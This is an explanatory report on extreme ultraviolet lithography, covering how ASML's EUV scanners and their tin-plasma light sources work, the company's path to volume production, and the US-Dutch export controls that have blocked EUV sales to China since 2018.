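# China's effort to build its own EUV lithography machines and what it means for chip export controls

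## How chips are printed and how the tools are restricted

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the finest patterns on the most advanced computer chips, using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes and sells the machines. In 2019 the United States pushed the Dutch government to block the sale of one to China, and export controls have kept EUV machines out of the country ever since. China is now trying to build its own. In the meantime SMIC, its leading chip manufacturer, makes advanced chips with an older generation of machines bought from ASML.

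The US government wants to keep China behind in the computing power needed for artificial intelligence, according to *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. How long that can work depends a good deal on how soon Chinese factories can do without foreign chipmaking machines.

### The printing cycle

A chip factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon usually 300 mm across, and builds chips on it layer by layer. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, divides the work on each layer into seven steps. Machines first deposit a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material, then coat it with photoresist, or resist, a chemical that changes when light hits it. Next, a lithography scanner sends light through a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern for that layer, and its optics shrink the pattern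 and focus it on the resist. In an EUV machine, the light instead bounces off the mask and a series of mirrors, because almost everything absorbs EUV light, including glass. The scanner exposes one small rectangle of the wafer at a time, moving the wafer slightly between exposures, until copies of the pattern cover the disc. ASML gives the maximum size of each rectangle as 26 by 33 mm for its standard EUV model.

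After exposure, the fab bakes and develops the wafer. With the most common kind of resist, the parts the light hit become soluble and wash away, as Li explains in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (2023). Reactive gases then etch the film where the resist has washed away. The fab may also fire ions into the silicon to adjust its conductivity. Finally, it strips the remaining resist and begins the next layer.

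A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and making one takes hundreds of steps and up to four months, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*. Because some layers are much finer than others, chipmakers use EUV for the few most critical ones and deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which are older and cheaper to run, for most of the rest. A fab with EUV scanners therefore still needs many DUV scanners. If China built its own EUV machines but couldn't get DUV machines, it still couldn't make a complete advanced chip.

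### How fine a line a scanner can print

The limit comes from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / NA

In a row of parallel lines with gaps as wide as the lines, the pitch is the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. The half-pitch is half that distance, which is the width of one line. The wavelength is that of the light. NA is the numerical aperture, which ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* describes as a measure of how much light the optics can collect and focus. A larger NA allows finer lines. The factor k1 covers everything else, including the resist, how the light strikes the mask, and the deliberate distortions that engineers draw into the mask so that the pattern prints correctly. Better process engineering lowers k1, but ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit.

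With typical values, the formula gives:

| Type of scanner | Wavelength | NA | k1 | Half-pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 0.28 | about 40 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 0.32 | about 13 nm |
| High-aperture ("High-NA") EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 0.32 | about 8 nm |

Immersion DUV is the generation just before EUV. It keeps a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35, the highest in the industry according to ASML's product page for one such scanner, the *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i*. Its resolution can improve very little further. ASML rates another immersion scanner, the *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*, at 38 nm, which implies a k1 of about 0.27. Even at the theoretical minimum k1 of 0.25, the resolution would be 36 nm. Printing 13 nm lines in one exposure with 193 nm light would require an aperture of about 4.

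Chipmakers without EUV get around this with multi-patterning, which splits one fine pattern into several coarser processing steps that the older scanner can handle. This takes longer and causes more defects, but SMIC's advanced chips depend on it.

EUV cuts the wavelength by a factor of 14, but its smaller aperture offsets some of the gain in resolution. High-NA EUV recovers part of that loss with a larger aperture. The 13 nm and 8 nm in the table match the figures in *The High NA EUV exposure tool*, by van Schoot, Lok and colleagues at ASML and its optics supplier Zeiss. Moving from EUV to High-NA EUV makes features 1.7 times smaller. Because they shrink in both dimensions, 2.9 times as many transistors fit in the same area, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE:5200B*.

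### Why a "7 nm" chip has no 7 nm parts

The "7 nm", "5 nm" and "2 nm" in news reports are names for nodes, or generations of manufacturing process. They long ago stopped corresponding to any measurement on the chip, so they don't match the half-pitches above.

Node names used to match the size of real features on a chip. Until the mid-1990s, Moore explains in *The Node Is Nonsense*, two important dimensions were about equal: the half-pitch of the metal wiring and the length of the transistor's gate, the part that switches the current. The node was named after both. Each generation shrank them by 30 percent, which halves the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49) and so doubles the number that fit. Later the two dimensions diverged, but the naming continued. Transistors at the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates. By 2011, when Intel changed the shape of its transistors at the 22 nm node, the number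 had "absolutely no meaning", according to the Intel veteran Paolo Gargini. The gates were 26 nm long and the wiring had a half-pitch of 40 nm.

Moore cites an industry roadmap that gives the 5 nm node a spacing of 48 nm from one gate to the next and a metal pitch of 36 nm. Half that metal pitch is 18 nm, which a standard EUV scanner can print in a single exposure but an immersion scanner can't.

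When a claim about Chinese chips includes a node name, readers can infer roughly how densely the maker packed the transistors (about 100 million per square millimetre at 7 nm, according to Moore), but not which scanner printed them, how many exposures each layer took, or how many of the chips worked. Two companies can both sell "5 nm" chips even if one spends far more per working chip.

### What a factory needs besides fine lines

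High resolution alone does not make a lithography tool suitable for mass-producing chips. In 2025, officials in Hangzhou announced an electron-beam lithography tool called Xizhi, with a line width of 8 nm, the same figure as ASML's best. But Xizhi draws its pattern directly on the wafer, point by point. As CSIS points out, that is far too slow for mass production, and such tools are used to make masks and prototypes and for research.

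Xizhi lacks throughput, the number of wafers a scanner exposes per hour. ASML's current standard EUV scanner, the NXE:3800E, has a specification of 220 wafers per hour. ASML counts 96 exposures per wafer in that test, so the machine makes nearly six exposures every second while moving a wafer-sized table back and forth between them. The figure also assumes that each patch of resist receives a dose of 30 millijoules of light energy per square centimetre. A resist that needs twice the dose takes about twice as long to expose unless the light source is twice as strong, which is why much of the history of EUV concerns the power of the light source.

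Rated throughput is also much higher than what the machines achieve in a real fab. The previous model, the NXE:3600D, was rated at 160 wafers an hour, or 3,840 a day. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues at ASML, 2023) reports that one such machine first passed 3,000 wafers in a single day in February 2022. Over that year, 51 machines exposed more than half a million wafers each, an average of about 1,400 a day. ASML had shipped 181 machines by then, but some of the others were older models or had arrived partway through the year, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, these were the best-supported lithography machines in the world, and most of them ran well below their rated speed.

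Overlay is how accurately one printed layer lines up with the layer below. The NXE:3800E, an EUV scanner, keeps the overlay error between one machine and another to 0.9 nm, while the NXT:1980Fi, an immersion scanner meant for somewhat less demanding layers, keeps it to 2.5 nm. Those errors are 5 percent and 14 percent of the width of an 18 nm line. Multi-patterning makes the problem worse because some versions print neighbouring lines of the same layer in separate exposures, so any misalignment changes the gap between them.

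Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work, and with so many layers, small losses compound quickly. If a chip has 100 layers and each layer ruins 1 percent of the remaining good chips, only 37 percent survive (0.99 to the power of 100). If each layer ruins 0.1 percent, 90 percent survive. Real defects aren't spread so evenly, but compounding is why a process that looks nearly perfect at each step can still lose money.

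Uptime, which ASML also calls "availability", is the share of time a machine is fit to run. High-NA EUV shows how late in development uptime problems get solved. These machines cost about $400 million each, and ASML and Intel finished assembling the first commercial one at an Intel site in 2024. In February 2026 ASML's technology chief put their uptime at roughly 80 percent, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-ASML says next-gen EUV tools ready to mass-produce chips* (2026). Reuters added that although the machines were technically ready, chipmakers would need two to three years of testing and development to fit them into their production. By July uptime had reached 84 percent, and van Gerven reports in *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (2026) that the company wanted 90 percent by the fourth quarter and 93 percent eventually.

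ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reported in July that Intel was shipping some of its laptop processors with certain layers printed on High-NA machines, at yields equal to those from standard EUV. The gap between the first complete machine and the first product was therefore about two years. But unlike a first-time builder, ASML had a decade of EUV experience and a design that shares most of its main modules with a machine already in mass production.

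For these reasons, volume production, meaning commercial output in a working fab at a usable yield, is a much better marker of progress than a prototype or a batch of test chips. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project and the publication The Substrate, likewise doesn't count light from a source or a few working chips made under controlled conditions.

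### Why AI needs so many good transistors

An AI accelerator is a processor that does a very large number of multiplications and additions at once. Fitting more transistors into a given area lets it do more of these calculations in parallel. Developers connect thousands of accelerators to train a single large model, and at that scale electricity costs and cooling also become limits, so efficiency matters as much as density. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the industry, said its 3 nm process would fit up to 70 percent more logic into the same area than its 5 nm process and use up to 30 percent less power at the same speed, according to WikiChip. The older process would therefore need up to about 1.4 times as much power for the same work.

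A country with only older processes can make up some of the difference by using more chips and building more power stations. But that requires a lot of wafers, and accelerators are so large that their yields tend to be low. The largest nearly fill the 26 by 33 mm rectangle that a scanner can expose, so a wafer holds only a few dozen, and a single speck of dust can ruin an entire chip. AI systems also need large amounts of fast memory, and memory makers have become heavy users of EUV too.

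### What governments can restrict

A government that wants to limit another country's chips can act at four points.

A government can restrict exports of finished chips, such as AI accelerators. This works right away, but it doesn't limit what the target country's own fabs produce.

Export controls can restrict the sale of machines, especially scanners, but also the deposition, etching and measurement tools that a fab needs. Such a ban stops a fab from expanding but doesn't affect the machines it already has, which last a long time. ASML says that about 95 percent of the systems it sold in the past 30 years are still in use.

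Export controls can restrict components. AI Futures Project counts more than 100,000 in an EUV machine, and ASML has about 5,100 suppliers. Controls on components target a country that is building its own machines. They are hard to enforce because parts such as bearings and valves have many innocent uses and can pass through several intermediaries.

A government can also restrict repair and software. Scanners need spare parts, visits from engineers and constant correction by software. ASML writes that its systems could not print the small features of advanced chips without this correction. Of the four kinds of restriction, only this one affects machines a country already owns, which probably makes it the harshest. It also gives the owner a strong motive to learn to make the repairs without outside help.

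An export licence is a government's permission to ship a controlled item to a given customer or destination. The Netherlands, for example, requires one before ASML can send an immersion DUV scanner outside the European Union.

The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign companies and organisations that suppliers need a licence to deal with. Its terms vary. *Export restrictions imposed on 36 entities*, by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes one group of additions for which the department required a licence for every item under US export rules. The department also applied a "presumption of denial", which means officials refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades them to grant it.

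The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods that companies make abroad with US technology or parts. BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* (BIS is the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls) sets out several versions, and the one tied to the Entity List has two conditions. First, the goods, or essential equipment in the plant that made them, must come directly from certain US technology or software. Second, the seller must know that one of certain listed companies is a party to the deal or will use the goods in its own products. If both conditions are met, the seller needs a US licence, even when the goods go straight from Taiwan to China.

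ASML is a Dutch company, but its machines are partly made in the United States. Van Schoot and colleagues show that the light source for the High-NA machine comes from San Diego and the module that holds the mask comes from Wilton, Connecticut. American parts like these give the US government leverage over the Dutch government that it would not have if the machines were entirely European.

### What it means for a restriction to last

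A control's durability is how long it keeps denying a capability before substitutes make it ineffective. The date when that happens depends on how much of the capability one has in mind and how good it has to be.

The export controls meant to keep China from making advanced chips have not stopped it from making 7 nm chips, which SMIC produces with imported immersion scanners. AI Futures Project argues that the controls still limit quantity, because China can't expand its 7 nm output without either good immersion scanners of its own or more imports, which the Dutch government has to approve. The gap in quality has grown, since TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018 and now makes 2 nm chips. AI Futures Project also argues that home-built immersion DUV machines would give China more AI chips, while home-built EUV machines would give it better ones in large volumes.

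People can reasonably disagree about what should count as success for China's EUV effort. AI Futures Project requires large-scale commercial use, which is the right test if the worry is China matching American AI companies chip for chip. But a government can keep funding a process after its costs exceed what customers will pay, when a commercial fab would give it up. CSIS describes Chinese technology funding as massive and not much concerned with efficiency. Beijing might run fifty EUV scanners even if they had a quarter of the throughput of ASML's and a poor yield, which would make them a commercial failure anywhere else.

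## How ASML made EUV lithography work, 1997 to today

ASML is the only company that has taken EUV lithography from the laboratory to commercial chip production, as China is now trying to do. It started its EUV programme in 1997, and the first phone with an EUV-printed chip went on sale in 2019. For much of that time, ASML's machines could print fine patterns, but only slowly, because too little light reached the wafer.

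### Making the light

ASML produces EUV light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, by hitting tin with a laser until the tin becomes plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost many of their electrons. These charged atoms, or ions, emit the EUV light.

Gas pressure forces molten tin from a heated vessel through a filter and a tiny nozzle, and vibrations break the jet into small drops that merge into larger ones as they fly. *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (Fomenkov, 2019), a talk by an ASML engineer, describes the source chipmakers were using at the time. The droplets were 27 micrometres across and travelled at 80 metres per second, and 50,000 reached the laser every second, so they were 1.6 mm apart. Each burst of plasma disturbs the droplets behind it, so a more powerful source needs wider gaps, which require faster droplets. A droplet also moves its own width in about a third of a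 microsecond, so the laser's timing has to be much more precise than that.

The laser hits each droplet twice. A weak pre-pulse flattens the droplet into a disc about 400 micrometres wide. The main pulse, whose beam is about as wide as the disc, then turns it into plasma. The disc absorbs the main pulse better than a round droplet would, but only if the pre-pulse lands in the right place. *Laser-to-droplet alignment sensitivity relevant for laser-produced plasma sources of extreme ultraviolet light* (2018) explains that getting the most EUV out of the laser requires careful control over the target's shape.

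The German company Trumpf makes the laser, which uses carbon dioxide gas to emit infrared light with a wavelength of 10.6 micrometres. Each pulse passes through a chain of four amplifiers, and by Fomenkov's figures, 21.5 kilowatts reach the droplets. Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited* calls it the most powerful laser system ever made in series.

ASML chose carbon dioxide lasers for their conversion efficiency, the share of the drive laser's energy that becomes usable EUV light. Solid-state lasers, with wavelengths of 1 or 2 micrometres, take up less space and waste less electricity. Behnke, Schupp and colleagues (2021), in *Extreme ultraviolet light from a tin plasma driven by a 2-µm-wavelength laser*, define usable light as light within a 2 percent band around 13.5 nm that is emitted into the half-sphere facing the laser. In the experiments they review, 1-micrometre lasers mostly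 convert 2 or 3 percent of their energy, while carbon dioxide lasers convert about 5 percent at the Japanese company Gigaphoton and about 6 percent at ASML. The shorter-wavelength laser makes a denser plasma, which reabsorbs much of its own light and spreads it over wavelengths that the mirrors don't reflect.

A bowl-shaped mirror called the collector gathers the light. The mirror is part of an ellipsoid, so it reflects light from the plasma at one focus to the other, called the intermediate focus. There the light leaves the source and enters the scanner. The source power ASML quotes is the power at the intermediate focus.

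The collector mirror faces 50,000 tin explosions a second, and tin on its surface blocks EUV. ASML protects the mirror with hydrogen at about a thousandth of atmospheric pressure. The gas slows the fast ions and carries tin vapour away from the mirror. Hydrogen atoms also react with tin that has already settled, forming a gas (SnH4) that the pumps remove. On an early production model, the NXE:3300B, the collector still lost 0.6 percent of its reflectivity per billion pulses. At 50,000 pulses a second, that is about 2.6 percent a day, and replacing the collector took 120 hours. ASML later cut the loss to 0.15 percent per billion pulses while tripling the power. It also cut the replacement time to 28 hours, then to under 8.

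By Fomenkov's figures for the 250 W source, 21.5 kilowatts of laser power at a conversion efficiency of 6 percent produces 1,290 W of usable EUV. The collector reflects 41 percent of what reaches it, and ASML holds back 10 percent to keep the dose steady, which leaves 476 W. Only 250 W reaches the intermediate focus. Fomenkov doesn't itemise the other losses, but conversion efficiency is measured over a whole half-sphere, and some of that light misses the collector. The hydrogen also absorbs a little. A laboratory can therefore match ASML's conversion efficiency and still be far from matching its source.

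### From the source to the wafer

Air absorbs EUV, so the light has to travel through a vacuum all the way to the wafer. This limits which materials engineers can use, because many release gas in a vacuum and contaminate the mirrors.

Four mirrors in the illuminator shape the light and direct it onto the mask. Six more form the projection optics, which shrink the mask's pattern fourfold. Zeiss SMT, a subsidiary of the German optics company Zeiss, makes them. *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* (Es'kin, Ivanov and Martynova, 2026) reports that each mirror carries 40 to 50 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers and reflects about 70 percent of the light. A single boundary between the two materials reflects very little, but the reflections from many boundaries reinforce one another if each pair of layers is about half a wavelength thick, or 7 nm.

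This works only if each pair of layers is the right thickness. If the pairs are 1 percent too thick, an error of 0.07 nm, which is much less than the width of an atom, the mirror reflects best at a wavelength 0.135 nm too long. The usable band is only 0.27 nm wide. The shape of the mirror matters just as much. A common rule of thumb in optics is that a sharp image requires a total error of no more than a fourteenth of a wavelength, which is just under 1 nm here. A bump on a mirror adds an error of twice its height, because the light travels in and back out, and six mirrors share the allowance. That leaves each mirror about 0.2 nm, and a scanner probably needs to do better than the rule of thumb. Smaller-scale roughness scatters the light and lowers the contrast of the image, an effect that Shintake (2024), in *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?*, compares to fog.

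The mask is also a mirror, with a light-absorbing pattern on top. Light hits it 6 degrees off the perpendicular so that the reflected beam doesn't run straight back into the incoming one. Because the scanner copies the mask dozens of times onto every wafer, one particle on the mask can ruin the same spot on every copy. ASML's target for mass production was less than one new particle per 10,000 wafers, and it had roughly reached that level by 2019 through measures that included cleaner parts and a curtain of hydrogen. Chipmakers can also cover the mask with a pellicle, a very thin membrane that keeps particles out of focus. But light has to pass through the pellicle twice, and the pellicles of 2018 let through 83 percent each time, so using one blocked 31 percent of the light overall.

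EUV light exposes the resist unevenly because its energy arrives in fewer, larger packets. Each EUV photon carries 92 electronvolts, about 14 times as much as a photon from an immersion DUV scanner, so the same dose contains only about a fourteenth as many photons. At 30 millijoules per square centimetre, about 20 photons land on each square nanometre, and the resist absorbs only some of them. By chance, some places get noticeably fewer than others. Shintake notes that making logic chips in volume requires fewer than 3 failures in 100 billion contacts (the tiny vertical connections between layers), so even very rare shortfalls matter. Chipmakers can reduce the randomness with a higher dose, but then each wafer takes longer.

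The wafer stage has to position the wafer to within about a nanometre while it speeds up and slows down several times a second. EUV light also heats the wafer, which makes it expand. Silicon expands by 2.6 parts per million per degree, so warming a 300 mm wafer by a thousandth of a degree widens it by 0.8 nm. That is nearly the whole overlay error that ASML allows on its current machines, so the scanner has to measure and correct for the expansion continuously.

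### The light budget

The mirrors absorb nearly all the light. If each reflection preserves 70 percent, 2.8 percent remains after ten reflections (0.7^10). The mask adds an eleventh reflection, which reduces this to 2.0 percent. Shintake assumes 65 percent for each mirror, which leaves 1.3 percent after ten reflections and 0.9 percent after eleven.

The time needed to expose a wafer then follows from

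exposure time = dose × wafer area / (power at intermediate focus × transmission)

where transmission is the share of the light that gets from the intermediate focus to the wafer.

At the end of 2017, ASML began shipping the NXE:3400B with a 250 W source. ASML specified the machine's throughput at a dose of 20 millijoules per square centimetre, so a 300 mm wafer, with an area of 707 square centimetres, needs 14.1 joules. If 2.0 percent of the source's power reaches the wafer, it receives 4.9 W and the exposure takes 2.9 seconds. At that rate the machine would print about 1,250 wafers an hour. ASML's specification was at least 125, or one every 29 seconds.

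The formula is out by a factor of ten partly because a scanner spends much of its time not exposing anything. For the next model, the NXE:3400C, ASML specifies at least 170 wafers an hour at a dose of 20 millijoules per square centimetre and at least 135 at a dose of 30, or 21.2 and 26.7 seconds per wafer. The higher dose adds 5.5 seconds, so exposure at the lower dose should take about 11 seconds. The other 10 seconds don't depend on the dose. The machine spends them swapping and aligning wafers, and stopping, turning and accelerating the stage between 96 exposures.

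Even so, 11 seconds is almost four times what the formula gives. Delivering 14.1 joules in 11 seconds takes only 1.3 W, about 0.5 percent of 250 W. Mirrors that reflect 65 percent of the light instead of 70 would explain more than half the gap. The rest probably comes from several smaller losses. The mirrors don't all reflect exactly the same band of wavelengths, so only the light in the overlap gets through. The scanner exposes each rectangle by sweeping it past a narrow strip of light, and at both ends of the sweep part of the strip falls outside the rectangle. The 96 rectangles also cover 17 percent more area than the wafer has, because those around the rim hang over the edge.

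According to Laser Focus World, the whole machine uses more than 1 megawatt of power. Less than two millionths of that power reaches the wafer as EUV light.

Because the losses multiply, slightly worse mirrors waste much more light. With 60 percent reflectivity instead of 70, eleven reflections keep only 0.36 percent of the light, less than a fifth as much. Suppose a new manufacturer's machine had such mirrors and a 100 W source but otherwise matched the NXE:3400C. It could still make excellent test chips, but by the same arithmetic it would print only a little over 20 wafers an hour.

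### From the first consortium to the first phones

Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telecoms company NTT, projected the first EUV images in the mid-1980s. His audience at a 1986 conference didn't believe the method had a future, according to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), ASML's own history of the project. American researchers met similar doubts, but the US Department of Energy funded EUV work at its national laboratories.

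In 1997 Intel, AMD and Motorola set up EUV LLC to pay for more EUV research, under a $250 million agreement with the US government. The company contracted with the Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. The programme was supposed to last three years but ran for six (Gwyn and Wurm, *EUV LLC*, 2008). ASML began its own programme, also in 1997, under the physicist Jos Benschop. In 1998 it formed a European consortium with Zeiss and Oxford Instruments, which began working with the Americans a year later.

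ASML put a small team to work on a prototype in 2001. In 2006 it shipped two "alpha demo tools", one to the research centre imec in Belgium and one to a university site in Albany, New York. ASML (2006) announced that one of them had printed 35 nm features across the full 26 mm width of the exposure field. But the imec machine processed only about one wafer every 20 hours. In 2008 the Albany site used its machine to make the first full-size EUV test chips.

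The NXE:3100, a pre-production model, came next. Samsung received the first one in 2010. Chipmakers had planned to have EUV in production around then, but it was delayed, mostly because of the light source, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML's road to 1000-watt EUV source power*.

| Machine | First shipped | Source power | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha demo tool | 2006 | not known | about 0.05 |
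| NXE:3100 | 2010 | 11 W (in 2012) | up to 7 |
| NXE:3300B | 2013 | 80 W | not known |
| NXE:3400B | 2017 | 250 W | at least 125, at a dose of 20 |
| NXE:3400C | 2019 | over 250 W | at least 170, at a dose of 20 |
| NXE:3800E | 2024 | roughly 500 to 600 W | at least 220, at a dose of 30 |

The 11 W figure comes from Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography has yet to find its way into the fab*, which describes it as the power reaching the resist. That can't be right, because 11 W at the resist would expose a wafer in less than two seconds, and the machine would have printed far more than seven wafers an hour. The figure is consistent with that rate if it refers to the power of the source.

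The NXE:3100's laser already averaged 15 kilowatts. From that machine to the 250 W source, laser power rose about 1.4-fold and EUV power about 23-fold. The comparison is rough, because Laser Focus World and Fomenkov may have measured the laser at different points, but most of the improvement must have come from using the laser's energy better. The pre-pulse was one of the biggest steps. Cymer, the San Diego company that supplied ASML's light sources, had reached 40 to 55 W by early 2013 after adding a pre-pulse and a fourth amplifier. Better droplets, cleaner collectors and tighter dose control followed. None of this looks much like a breakthrough, which may be why ASML's forecasts were so bad. Benschop told Hofman that customers would hold up ASML's old source-power roadmaps at conferences and point out how far short of them it had fallen.

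At 250 W, EUV became economical. The machines were available only about 90 percent of the time, still poor by chipmakers' standards, but Samsung and TSMC accepted their productivity in 2018. EUV machines had exposed about 2 million wafers from 2011 through 2017, according to Fomenkov's totals, nearly all for development. Commercial 7 nm chips with EUV layers arrived in 2019, first in Samsung's Galaxy Note10 phones. TSMC began using EUV for 5 nm chips in 2020. Benschop has said he once expected volume production in 2006.

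After the first NXE:3100 produced light at a customer's site, it took nine more years for a product made with EUV to reach shops. Problems with the light source explain much of the delay, but Benschop points out that chipmakers also needed one or two nodes to learn how to use EUV. They had to improve masks, resists and design software alongside the scanner, and a change to any one of these could cause problems with the others. A better light source would have let chipmakers run their experiments much faster, but they would still have had to do this work.

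### Who paid, and why Nikon and Canon gave up

ASML invested more than €6 billion in EUV research and development over 17 years, according to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*. It had almost no EUV revenue for most of that time. In 2012 its three most important customers, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, agreed to help fund the research for five years and took stakes in ASML in return. All three expected to need the machine but couldn't build it themselves, and the shares would give them part of the profit if it worked. A year later ASML bought Cymer, which brought the most troublesome part of the machine in-house.

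Nikon and Canon were leaders in lithography in the 1990s, and Japan had its own national EUV programmes. Nikon, Canon, ASML and Silicon Valley Group, an American scanner maker, all sought licences to EUV LLC's technology, according to the encyclopedia article *Extreme ultraviolet lithography*. ASML bought Silicon Valley Group in 2001, which strengthened its claim to the American research.

AI Futures Project argues that Nikon and Canon failed at EUV for economic reasons. Building a machine that earned money for both its maker and its buyers was harder than making EUV light and printing a pattern. It took well over a decade of spending with little to sell, which ASML could survive because its customers shared the cost. Losing immersion scanner sales to ASML probably hurt Nikon too, since those sales might have financed its EUV work. ASML now has 98.7 percent of the immersion market, where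 Nikon is its main competitor. Canon has since turned to nanoimprint, which stamps the pattern into the resist mechanically. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* reports that no major contract chipmaker has committed to using it to make logic chips in volume.

If this account is right, a Chinese manufacturer has an advantage over Nikon and Canon, since the state can cover its losses for as long as it likes. But ASML's investors, besides providing money, also ran its early machines in some of the world's best fabs and told ASML what was wrong with the machines.

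### ASML's machines today

Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports that the NXE:3800E, the current standard model, processes 230 wafers an hour, slightly more than its original specification. Accounts of its source power vary. Es'kin and colleagues put today's commercial sources above 400 W, while Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output by 50%* (2026) gives the present level as 600 W. If the machine loses as much light as the NXE:3400C and spends a little less time between exposures, the light budget suggests between 500 and 600 W. The shorter time between exposures is a reasonable assumption, since van Gerven, in *ASML's high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools*, attributes part of the higher throughput to more powerful wafer stages.

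ASML expects to build about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, up from 44 in 2025. It plans to raise its capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and perhaps by another 30 percent in 2028, which would allow roughly 110 machines a year. It still doesn't expect to meet demand. Only ten High-NA machines were running in early September 2026, at four customers. Samsung plans to follow Intel into volume production with them in 2028, and TSMC plans to wait until 2030 or 2031.

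In February 2026 ASML demonstrated a 1,000 W EUV source. One pulse flattens each tin droplet, a second thins it out, and the main pulse turns it into plasma (Tom's Hardware, *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech*). The source uses 100,000 droplets a second, compared with about 60,000 in today's sources (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*). Michael Purvis, ASML's lead technologist for the source, sees a fairly clear path to 1,500 W.

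But more power helps less and less. By the same arithmetic, exposing a wafer at 1,000 W and a dose of 30 would take about 4 seconds. ASML's goal for such a machine is 330 wafers an hour, or one every 11 seconds, so the scanner would spend most of its time moving things. To reach that goal, ASML has to make the stages faster. It also has to deal with the extra heat in the mask, wafer and mirrors, and with pellicles that might not survive, as Van de Kerkhof (2023) of ASML warned.

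It is unclear when customers will get this machine. ASML told Reuters that customers could process 330 wafers an hour by 2030, but the ASML roadmap that Tom's Hardware examined lists 260 an hour in 2027, 300 in 2030 or 2031, and 330 only in 2032 or 2033. ASML's record makes the later dates look more realistic. In 2019 Fomenkov reported a demonstration of 500 W in 15-millisecond bursts, with the source on only 3 percent of the time. He noted that such results had usually taken about two years to become products, but a source of roughly that power seems to have reached customers only in 2024, with the NXE:3800E.

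### What outsiders can learn and what they can't

The light source took longer to develop than any other part. ASML had expected the optics to be the hardest problem, but Zeiss solved it early enough that it dropped off the list of critical issues. Zeiss was already one of the best optics companies in the world when it started, so ASML's timeline is a poor guide to how long a less experienced manufacturer would need to make the mirrors.

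Much of the source's design is public. Fomenkov's slides give the size, speed and spacing of the droplets, the width of both laser beams and the chemistry that cleans the collector. Academic groups publish on the plasma, and Behnke and colleagues tabulate how well different lasers work. Patents cover much more. Outsiders can also see which routes ASML abandoned. For example, it pursued liquid xenon as the fuel before turning to tin, and it settled on tin with a carbon dioxide laser in 2006. A Chinese team can start from that choice, which is one reason to expect it to move faster than ASML did.

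How to make all of this run for weeks is harder to find in print. By 2019 an ASML collector could last for more than 100 billion pulses, or about 23 days of continuous operation, and a droplet generator ran for more than 700 hours on average. Those numbers depend on details such as how the hydrogen flows around the vessel, how the nozzle stays clear, and what the control software does when a droplet drifts. People who have spent years on the machine carry much of this in their heads. Hummler, for instance, has been the lead system engineer for the last three generations of ASML's EUV sources. This is probably even truer of polishing and measuring mirrors at Zeiss, where examining a finished mirror reveals little about how it was made.

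ASML's contracts also bar its core suppliers from selling EUV components to other companies, according to AI Futures Project. Zeiss SMT, which is 24.9 percent owned by ASML, supplies its EUV optics only to ASML, and ASML now owns Cymer outright. Even without export controls, a Chinese company building an EUV scanner would have to make its own mirrors and light source, find other suppliers, or get ASML's parts secondhand.

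## The refusal to license EUV machines to China and the rules that followed, 2018 to 2025

A Chinese chipmaker ordered an EUV machine from ASML in April 2018. ASML has never named the buyer, but Nikkei identified it as SMIC, according to Silicon UK's *US 'Pressured' Netherlands To Block China Chip Equipment Sale*. The Dutch government granted an export licence for the $150 million machine that year, but ASML never shipped it.

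### How the United States stopped the sale

US officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. At the time, they could require a licence for many foreign-made products going to China if US components made up more than 25 percent of the value. The Commerce Department audited the EUV machine and found that it fell short of that threshold, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, so US officials had to try to persuade the Dutch government to block the sale.

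Defence officials from the two countries met at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and again in January 2019. In June 2019 Mike Pompeo, the US secretary of state, urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to block the sale. The licence expired unused on 30 June. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, he received an intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired ASML's technology. The Dutch government normally considers renewals within eight weeks of expiry, but it did not grant a new licence in that time.

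The US ambassador, Pete Hoekstra, publicly confirmed the pressure in January 2020. He called EUV "extremely sensitive technology which does not belong in certain places", according to DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020). At that point, what people call the refusal was an expired licence and a new application that ASML was still waiting to hear about. The Dutch government, which doesn't comment on individual licences, probably found this convenient because it had no formal decision to defend to ASML or Beijing.

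They also didn't need a new law. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries coordinate controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its control list includes scanners that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, which covers EUV. The European Union copies the list into EU law, and each member state decides on licences for its own exporters.

The list did not cover immersion DUV scanners, which use light of exactly 193 nm, because of how it calculates resolution. It also covers scanners that can print features of 45 nm or less, but it calculates this size using the Rayleigh formula with a fixed k1 of 0.35. For an immersion scanner with a numerical aperture of 1.35, the formula gives 50 nm (193 × 0.35 / 1.35), although fabs use these scanners to print lines of about 38 nm. Governments therefore had to write new rules to restrict them.

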